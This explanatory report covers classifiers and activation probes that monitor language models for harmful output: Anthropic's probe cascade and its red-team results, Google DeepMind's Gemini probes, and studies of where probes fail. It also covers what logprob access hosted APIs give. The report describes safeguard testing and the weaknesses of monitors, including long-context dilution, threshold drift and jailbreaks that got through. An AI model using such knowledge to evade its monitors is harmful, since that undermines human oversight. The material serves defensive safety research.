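Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. The probe with neither change let through the most jailbreaks, each change helped on its own, and the combination worked best. The combination also did better than a method from the first Constitutional Classifiers that trains on the highest score so far and so learns from only one position at a time.

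The resulting scores are not probabilities in the sense discussed earlier. By design, the training keeps early scores from matching how often such exchanges turn out harmful, so a score of 0.1 after ten tokens doesn't mean a 10% chance of a harmful reply. This doesn't matter for a system that only compares the score with a threshold.

### Using every layer

A probe can read activations from one layer or several. With several, the developer joins the layers' vectors into one and trains a weight for each number in it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and it let through about 1.4% of the jailbreaks in their test set. Every smaller selection of layers they tested did worse.

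The researchers trained this probe on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that more data did not help. For labels, they used probabilities from a large classifier they had built from Claude Sonnet 4, although the ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

### Comparing the probe with separate classifiers

The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which Anthropic paid people to try to get past its safeguards. None of these people had written exchanges for the training data. The researchers compared the probe with two separate classifiers, both language models trained to judge exchanges. The larger was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller on an internal model about a third of its size.

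To make the comparison fair, they set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. At these thresholds, the probe let through fewer jailbreaks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one, even though it adds practically no computation.

But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report this without giving a rate. The equal thresholds don't rule it out, because WildChat covers many kinds of conversations, and two classifiers with the same overall refusal rate can refuse different kinds. A researcher who asks about chemistry every day could get many more false alarms than the 0.1% average suggests.

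The test may also slightly overstate the performance of all three classifiers, because it counts a jailbreak as blocked if a classifier flags the exchange at any point, even after the model has given part of a harmful answer.

The probe also ranked the jailbreak attempts differently from the separate classifiers, and this finding mattered more for the final system. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores had with each other. Combining classifiers is more useful when they tend to miss different things. The researchers combined the probe with a separate classifier by averaging their logits. If the classifier gives a harmful exchange a logit of −1 and the probe gives it 3, the average is 1 and the score is 0.73, so the probe makes up for the classifier's miss.

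Combining the probe with the larger classifier let through the fewest jailbreaks. This did substantially better than either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the same test set they used to compare the combinations, which would normally make the results look too good. That probably made little difference here, because equal weights were already close to the best for this pair.

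The comparison doesn't establish that the guarded model's activations contain evidence of harm that is absent from the text. The probe differs from the separate classifiers in using those activations, but it also uses a different and presumably larger model, and it is linear. The two separate classifiers are both fine-tuned language models, so it is not surprising that their scores are more similar to each other than to the probe's. A better test would add a probe on a separate model of the same size as the guarded one, given the same text.

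### The deployed cascade

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes the reply. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. If it exceeds the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a question about laboratory safety a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −4. The final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, a score of 0.33, so the classifier's negative logit outweighs the probe's positive one. In a simpler cascade, the final score after escalation would depend only on the second stage, but here the probe's score still counts.

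From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a system produces verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. This many false alarms is acceptable because an escalation uses some computation but doesn't affect the user.

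The paper compares four systems. Three of them are Anthropic's own new version of the 2025 guards, a single classifier that judges whole exchanges, and a cascade of two language models without a probe. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, which the paper calls a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Real queries refused | Red-team attempts | Serious flaws found |
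|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The saving from the probe follows almost directly from the third system's figures. In that system, the first stage used about 77% of the compute and sent about 10% of the traffic to the second stage. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute removes that 77% and leaves 6.4 of the 27.8 points. Sending 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage instead of 10% reduces the 6.4 points to 3.5.

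### What 3.5% and 0.05% refer to

The 3.5% is a share of the computation used by the earlier guards, not of the computation used to run Claude. In the 2025 paper, those guards added 23.7% to Claude's computation, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives a similar figure of about 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The two estimates may not share a baseline, because the new version of the earlier guards used different models from the original.

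The drop in refusal rate also depends on the comparison. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original guards' 0.38%, but the drop is about a third from the 0.073% of the new version of those guards. Both systems in the middle rows refused fewer queries than the final one, so the probe reduced costs without improving the refusal rate.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper gives it as the share of all production queries refused. If harmful queries are very rare, the two rates are nearly the same. But nobody reports having labelled the flagged exchanges, so an unknown number of the refusals may have been correct. The shadow deployment also doesn't provide a false negative rate, because measuring one would require finding harmful exchanges among the 99.95% that the system let through.

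*Constitutional Classifiers++* has two abstracts with different headline figures. The abstract for its poster at ICLR, a machine learning conference, gives a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 red-team queries. These figures are for the cascade of two language models, and the abstract mentions probes only as a further technique. The abstract in the conference proceedings, by Cunningham and colleagues, gives the figures for the final system, including a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the single exchange classifier. The poster's abstract probably comes from an earlier version of the paper.

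### How strong the evidence of robustness is

The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious flaw, after 30 hours of work, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. No attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe this system as the most robust of the four.

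The compute figures are much stronger evidence for the probe than these counts are. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 serious flaws. If flaws occurred independently, a system that was no better would still show one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The results are consistent with an improvement, but also with a final system that is about as robust as the previous cascade and uses one-eighth of the compute.

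The test conditions also changed. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic revised the payments and half of the questions before testing the two cascades. Paid participants may also miss flaws that specialists would find. For the cascade without a probe, no participant in the paid programme found an attack that worked on all the questions, but outside experts later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

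Anthropic also tested its own system. All the paper's authors work there, and the company chose the questions, the grading method and the thresholds. The paper thanks three outside organisations, including the British and American government institutes for AI safety testing, for attacking various versions of the system, but it reports no separate results from them. Outsiders can't repeat the probe experiments because they can't access Claude's activations.

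The design seems to have stayed in use. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, also run a probe on all traffic and pass suspicious conversations to a language model.

### Probes outside Anthropic

Independent studies of open-weight models support the basic idea, though mostly for prompts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models from four families. A hundred labelled examples of each kind were enough to train the probe, which added about 4 milliseconds of latency. The researchers did not test it against deliberate evasion.

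In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small non-linear probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of labelled replies, their probe had an F1 of 82.7%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard and 86.7% for MD-Judge. On the AEGIS 2.0 prompts, the probe had an F1 of 83.5% and WildGuard 81.9%. Khatri and colleagues took the guards' scores from other papers rather than running the guards themselves, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. They also conclude that the safety information is linearly separable, but they can't show this with non-linear, six-layer probes.

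Probes can also flag harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in an independent set. Anthropic's second stage can clear most such false alarms, but a probe that blocks replies on its own has no later check to correct them.

If the bank ran an open-weight assistant, it could train a probe on its own labelled conversations for little more than the cost of the labels. It is unclear whether the probe would detect bad investment advice, since these studies covered weapons, violence and similar harms. With a closed model, only the provider can read the activations and train the probe.

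## Where probes fail and what repairs them

A probe can do well on test examples that resemble its training data and then fail on texts from real users that differ from that data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. For example, the bank might train a probe on short customer questions, and a customer might then paste in a 200-page loan agreement.

Google DeepMind encountered this problem when it developed probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look much like everyday questions from programmers and security staff. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they guard. They classify only prompts, so the results don't show how well probes would detect harmful replies.

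### One harmful passage in a long prompt

The attack prompts used for training had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long-context tests used requests buried in program code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the attacks were built in a similar way.

The mean probe gives all those tokens equal weight, whereas an attention probe learns which ones should count more:

*A* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ, with *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ) and *s*ⱼ = *v* · *y*ⱼ

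Here *y*ⱼ is the activation vector at token *j* after a small neural network has transformed it. The learned vector *v* determines how harmful the token looks, and *q* determines how much weight the token gets in the average. The actual probes add up several such averages, called heads, each with its own *q* and *v*.

The rolling attention probe computes the same weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result.

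Suppose a text contains one harmful passage of ten tokens, each with a logit of 6, and every other token has a logit of −2. Suppose the attention probe gives a harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The table shows the final score when the text has 20 tokens and when it has 1,000.

| Aggregation | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Attention | 0.996 | 0.34 |
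| Rolling attention | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Attention slows the dilution of the harmful signal but can't stop it, because each of the 990 harmless tokens keeps a little weight. The rolling window avoids this because at some position it contains only the harmful passage, however long the rest of the text is.

The measured results follow the same pattern. The last column gives an overall error, explained below, that also covers short prompts and conversations.

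| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
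| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard model | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks and the attention probe 10.0%, so a test with short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

The moving-average and MultiMax probes have the opposite weakness. Both use the highest value anywhere in the text, which MultiMax takes from single tokens, so a longer text has more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored too high, a 1,000-token prompt would set off the probe 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The rolling attention probe reduces this risk by averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum.

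Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. The researchers chose the rolling attention probe for their further experiments because it achieved similar results after training only on shorter texts. Ordinary attention probes were among the best architectures tested on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source. A bank whose customers send only short questions may therefore gain little from the rolling window.

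The new architecture also didn't handle every kind of shift. The selected probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%. The probe's training data contained only 41 such attacks.

### Choosing how much each error counts

The researchers compared classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates, with weights of 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the false negative rate, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions. They chose each probe's threshold using the same measure on separate validation data.

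Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary prompts, misses 20% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless security questions. Its weighted error is (50 × 1% + 5 × 20% + 2 × 10%) / 57, or about 3.0%. Halving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts would lower this error as much as reducing the misses from 20% to 15%. This weighting suits a service where nearly every prompt is harmless.

In the paper's results table, one version of the rolling attention probe, which uses MultiMax's maximum when in operation, has an error of 2.50%. That is worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), and better only than the smallest model, Flash Lite (3.71%). This contradicts the statement in the paper's text that the probe outperforms all the language models. The table is the better guide, but its totals should also be treated with caution. Applying the stated weights to the published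 error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash instead of 2.04%, so the calculation must have included a step that the paper doesn't describe.

The ranking also depends on how heavily misses are weighted. When the researchers gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%. They could move the probe's threshold to suit the new weight, but Flash gave only verdicts, so its mistakes stayed the same. At the new threshold, however, the probe missed 39.4% of the multi-turn attacks. The ranking is less firm than the finding that the best probes perform roughly as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

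The differences among the top probes are too small to show which is best. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's program and kept the best versions, produced a probe with an error of 2.53%. That error was not statistically distinguishable from those of the rolling attention probes.

### A cascade with two thresholds

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google DeepMind's has two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

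A cascade that uses the probe for prompts with extreme scores and a language model for the rest can make fewer mistakes than either classifier alone. Suppose 8% of prompts have middle scores, and the probe is right about 60% of these and 99% of the others, while the language model is right about 97% of both groups. The probe alone makes mistakes on 4.1% of prompts, the language model alone on 3%, and the cascade on 1.2%, because it uses the more accurate classifier for each group.

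To find the thresholds, the researchers start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then use the probe instead to classify the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, beginning where this adds the least error for each language model call avoided. Sometimes the error falls because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that the language model gets wrong.

The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than Flash or the probe alone. The share is given as about 3% in an appendix, and the introduction's claim that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost also suggests a share below 8%. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

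The researchers report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, but defending against attackers who adapt to the probes remains an unsolved problem.

### Legitimate questions about dangerous subjects

A member of a bank's fraud team might ask an assistant how phishing emails persuade people to reveal their passwords, while a criminal might ask it to write a phishing email. The two requests share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can separate such requests, using 450 pairs that each match a harmful request with legitimate work on the same material.

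Schwarz, an independent researcher, trained simple probes on five open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Subtracting the average harmless activation vector from the average harmful one gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new request lies along it. Schwarz then used other examples from the same two datasets to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of harmful requests.

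On other broad test data, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. The next table shows the results of Schwarz applying the same thresholds to the 70 pairs in the main test. XSTest, in the last column, is a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 70 | XSTest requests blocked, of 250 |
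|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

For Llama, the probe blocked all but one of the legitimate requests in the main test, even though false-alarm rates on XSTest were low.

The probes still gave the harmful request the higher score in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, but scores also varied from subject to subject. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its legitimate partner 8, while a harmful request about fraud scores 6 and its partner 5. The probe orders both pairs correctly, yet any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the legitimate one about malware.

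Better thresholds helped only partly. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the false positive and false negative rates was still 22.9% to 32.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. More elaborate probes trained on the same 200 examples made the opposite mistake, blocking at most 21.4% of legitimate requests but catching only 20.0% to 67.1% of harmful ones.

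The probes seem to fail mainly because of their training data. A classifier that used only word frequencies also separated the broad test data almost perfectly, but performed near chance on the pairs. This suggests that AdvBench and Alpaca differ so much in vocabulary that a probe can separate them without learning what makes a request harmful.

When Schwarz trained new probes on the pairs, the average error on unseen pairs fell to between 3.6% and 11.4% for the three models tested, so the activations did contain useful information. But a word-frequency classifier trained on the pairs also ranked requests well. The wording of the pairs must therefore contain clues, and the probes may have learned some of those instead of the requested action.

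Training on a larger and more varied set of requests, with none of the pairs included, also helped. Schwarz trained probes on about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, using methods that account for how activations normally vary. On the main test, these probes caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of legitimate ones. On the other three sets of pairs, they blocked at most 14% of legitimate requests but caught only 56% to 91% of harmful ones. Other parts of the method changed too, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

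Google DeepMind's results also suggest that training on difficult harmless examples helps. The training data included legitimate security requests. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short legitimate security requests in the test set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%.

Schwarz's test puts the method at a disadvantage because its main probes are much simpler than those at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz alone reviewed and labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels but rated the requests as made in a similar way in only 72.1% of the pairs. The test covers only prompts, and its error rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

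Some cases will remain that no probe can resolve. If the fraud analyst and the criminal send exactly the same words, the activations will be the same too. The bank would have to use information from outside the prompt, such as whether the person has logged in as a member of the fraud team.

### Asking the model to classify before reading its activations

Another repair builds on the suffix probe, which reads the activations at the end of text added to the prompt. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) examines which part of the added text helps the probe.

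One method appends a short instruction to the user's prompt, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The model never writes this classification. The probe reads the activations at the instruction's last token, then the software discards the instruction and the model answers the original prompt. The instruction is only 29 tokens long, and the model doesn't have to process the prompt a second time.

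David and Fomin tested three open-weight models on 13 benchmarks. They trained each probe on 12 of the benchmarks and tested it on the remaining one. The table gives the change in area under the ROC curve, in percentage points, averaged over the nine benchmarks that contain malicious prompts.

| Text added before reading | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
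| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify as "A" or "B" | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels "A" and "B" had no stated meaning, yet they worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" for ranking prompts. Asking for a classification therefore seems to matter more than explaining what to classify. However, naming the real classes caught more malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

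The malicious-or-benign instruction improved the probe's results on 22 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gains came where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, for example, the area under the curve for Llama rose from 81% to 91%. Classification instructions and other added texts also helped probes that combine many tokens, including attention and MultiMax probes, in 110 of 120 comparisons.

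David and Fomin suggest that the instruction makes malicious prompts from different sources look more alike in the activations. With the instruction, the Gemma probe's score for recognising malicious prompts from a new source rose from 0.74 to 0.93 on the same measure. This explanation fits Llama less well, because its probe already scored 0.93 without the instruction but still gained the most in the table. David and Fomin work at Zenity, a security company with an interest in such monitors, although they report the weak results for Qwen openly.

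The instruction improves the order of the scores but doesn't calibrate them, so the bank would still have to set a new threshold after adding the instruction. Schwarz's results show how much can go wrong at that step.

### When the guarded model changes

A probe can also fail when the guarded model changes, even if the inputs stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, modified the models, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, depending on the type. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of tests.

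New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still held the information but the old probes' weights no longer matched it. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through both versions of a model and learned to convert the new activations into the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost area or rose above 0.70.

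After a model update, a probe can still rank prompts well even though its old threshold no longer works. If the update adds 1 to the probe's logit for every prompt, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 18 tests on publicly released models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and then left it unchanged. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, so a check of ranking alone would have missed the failure.

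The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests but in only two of the other nine. In one test it fell by at least half, which usually means the probe misses more harmful prompts. The two groups differed in the kind of update and in the format of the prompts, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

Converting the activations did not reliably restore the target false positive rate. One version of the method left the rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. Choosing a new threshold was simpler and worked better. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold from the prompts' scores, which brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

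If the bank ran an open-weight assistant, it could keep 1,000 harmless prompts and, after each update, set the probe's threshold so that ten of them score above it. Resetting the threshold this way would not require new labels, but the bank would need labelled harmful prompts to check how many the probe still catches.

### Output confidence and factual errors

In the ForeSight comparison, activations predicted harmful replies better than the first token's logits did. Research on hallucinations, a different task, shows that activations don't always have the advantage. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven small open models 500 trivia questions and compared how well linear probes and the model's output confidence identified wrong answers. Output confidence is a score based on the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer.

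Output confidence did better than the probes for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. Roy and colleagues gave the probes a slight advantage by reporting each one's result at the best of five positions.

This result may not carry over to harmful content. A model that doesn't know an answer may spread its probability over several candidates, but a model can write harmful instructions with complete confidence. The result also doesn't hold for every kind of mistake. *Legible Failures* (2026) examined errors in connecting pieces of information within a prompt, and its probes detected them better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested. The probes kept that advantage with unfamiliar vocabulary, unfamiliar surrounding text and more distracting information.

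A probe can also give a warning before the model writes its first token, while output confidence can be measured only after the model has written at least part of an answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, this early warning was weak, with an area under the curve of 0.630, but the system could use it to trigger a source lookup before answering.

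## What each method needs, what hosted services return, and why they withhold the rest

Whether the bank can use a method depends on which numbers it requires and which of the two models they must come from. The table lists each kind of method under the lowest level of access at which it works.

| Access | Methods that need it from the guard model | Methods that need it from the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
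| Text | Written verdict; stated confidence | Any separate guard, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or StreamGuard |
| Repeated samples | Share of runs that end in "unsafe" | Rough estimates of token probabilities; share of continuations that turn out harmful |
| Top-k logprobs | Label-token score and its calibration; SelfGrader (20 tokens) | LADE (5 tokens); ProbGuard (50 tokens) |
| Full logits | LLaDA-Guard's score | The margin between refusal and compliance; MULI |
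| Activations | Probes on the guard | Linear and attention probes; ForeSight |
| Weights and gradients | Paraphrase training; UNIGUARD's confidence training | None, unless the bank also wants to retrain the model |

A bank that downloads an open-weight guard can use every method in the middle column. The model it guards is closed, so its provider decides which of the rows below "text" the bank can access.

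Repeated samples are a poor replacement for logprobs. If the bank asks the same question *n* times and counts how often a token comes first, its estimate of that token's probability *p* has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If "cannot" has a probability of 9%, estimating that probability from 100 calls gives a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes about 820 calls. A token with a probability of 0.01% would probably not appear at all. Estimating how often a partial reply turns out harmful also requires a service that lets the bank supply the beginning of the reply.

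Hosted services that return top-*k* logprobs typically limit *k* to 20 tokens per position, which is enough for LADE but not for ProbGuard as its developers built it. LLaDA-Guard needs the probabilities of words already in the reply, whereas these services return logprobs for the tokens that the model itself generates.

### Reading activations without holding the weights

A provider could return a model's activations to the bank with the reply and keep the weights on its own servers. The weights would let the bank copy the whole model, but the activations relate to only one text.

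The amount of data would be large but manageable. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 5,376 activations each, or about 333,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 300-token reply would take up 200 megabytes. A probe that uses a single layer would need only 3.2 megabytes.

The provider could also run the probe itself. The bank would send labelled conversations, and the provider would train a probe on the model's activations and return the probe's score with each reply. The bank would never see the activations and would depend on the provider to check the probe and its threshold after each model update.

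If the bank could choose the probe's weights freely, however, it could reconstruct the activations. Each linear probe gives one weighted sum of a layer's 5,376 numbers, so 5,376 suitably different probes on the same token would be enough to recover them all. To keep the activations private, a provider would have to limit the number of probes or return only a verdict. Even without such limits, the bank would have much less than the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, because it could not run other processes on the model.

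### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

The three companies' documented response formats have fields for text and sometimes for logprobs, but none for activations. The next table summarizes their documentation on logprobs for the models they offered in late 2026.

| Models | Logprobs according to the provider's documentation |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Apparently available if the model doesn't reason first |
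| Gemini (Google) | Up to 20 tokens at each position, though users' reports contradict this for Gemini 3 models |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Not available through the interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format |

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its Responses API, lists logprobs among the extra data that developers can request. The response then includes the logprob of each token in the reply, and the most likely alternatives with their logprobs. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings unless the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. The other three models do, which implies that they return logprobs with reasoning turned off, although OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

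The bank would therefore have to give up some capability to get logprobs. LADE could not work with Astra, which OpenAI presents as its most intelligent model, or with GPT-6.1 Sol, which it presents as nearly Astra's equal. With the remaining models, the bank would have to turn off reasoning, which could make the assistant worse at difficult questions. The same restriction applies if the bank uses an OpenAI model as the guard. The bank could probably compute a label-token score if Terra gave its verdict immediately, but not if Terra reasoned first.

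Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude instead. The interface ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the logprob field empty, without returning an error. A bank that switched its assistant to Claude could therefore lose its scores without noticing unless its software checked for the empty field. The page names several features that only Anthropic's native interface supports, and logprobs are not among them, which suggests that the native interface doesn't return them either.

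The bank can estimate Claude's probabilities from repeated samples, but slowly. The compatibility interface returns one reply per call, so 820 samples take 820 calls. Recent Claude models also reject any temperature below 1 and any top-p setting other than 0.99. A temperature of 1 suits counting because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A top-p of 0.99 excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold up to about 1% of the total probability, so they would never appear in the samples.

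Google's documentation describes the broadest access of the three. According to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, a developer can request the logprobs of the chosen tokens and of 1 to 20 top candidates at each position. The page lists some settings that the new Gemini 4 models reject, but logprobs are not among them. The API also returns Google's own safety ratings, which give a probability level for each harm category. The configurable categories are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, none of which is aimed at poor investment advice.

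Google's other pages make its position less clear. One English version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, with sample code for Gemini 2.5 Flash, has a section on logprobs. The Japanese version, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, has sample code for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and lacks that section. Google may have withdrawn the feature and removed the section, but neither page mentions a withdrawal.

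### What users have experienced

Developers who rely on Gemini's logprobs report that access has repeatedly appeared and disappeared. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 got an error about a daily limit on requests with logprobs after making three requests. Google then promoted the feature in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced its official introduction on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI models, and said the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box".

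Some users have since lost that access. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro stopped returning logprobs from one day to the next. The user's code suggests that they used the model as a classifier, with logprobs for five tokens. Another user added that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning them. But J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that 2.5 Flash returned logprobs while 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply in that thread says this is intended and Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs. It gives no reason, and a forum reply is weaker evidence than an official notice.

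Access to logprobs can depend as much on the interface as on the model. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer describes almost a year in which logprobs sometimes worked on Vertex AI, sometimes on the standard Gemini interface, and sometimes on neither. According to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, one of Google's newer interfaces has no logprob settings.

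Reports about OpenAI's models also conflict. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user shows an error stating that reasoning models don't support logprobs, but also confirms getting some from GPT-5.1. Another got them from GPT-5.1 only when the request asked for them in a particular way. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that no reasoning model has provided them since o1-preview. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, GPT-4.1 nano, an older model that doesn't reason first, accepted a request for 20 alternatives. If the rule for GPT-6 already applied to these earlier models, whether they returned logprobs would depend on whether reasoning was on, which would explain much of the conflict.

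A safety check that depends on a closed model's logprobs could therefore stop working suddenly. The bank would need to decide in advance whether its assistant should then withhold every reply or continue without the check.

### The same open-weight model, run locally or rented

If the bank rents an open-weight model from a host, it may not get logprobs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, examined OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Of the endpoints they could reach (an endpoint is one model served by one provider), 23% returned logprobs on request, for between 5 and 20 tokens. These included all the available models from xAI, several from OpenAI, and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

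The share of models available with logprobs may be higher than 23%, because several hosts can offer the same model. If ten hosts offer the same guard and two return logprobs, the bank can rent it from either of those two. The serving software may not be the obstacle. In the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*, another user explains to Jerome that TGI, a program for serving open-weight models, returns token logprobs on request.

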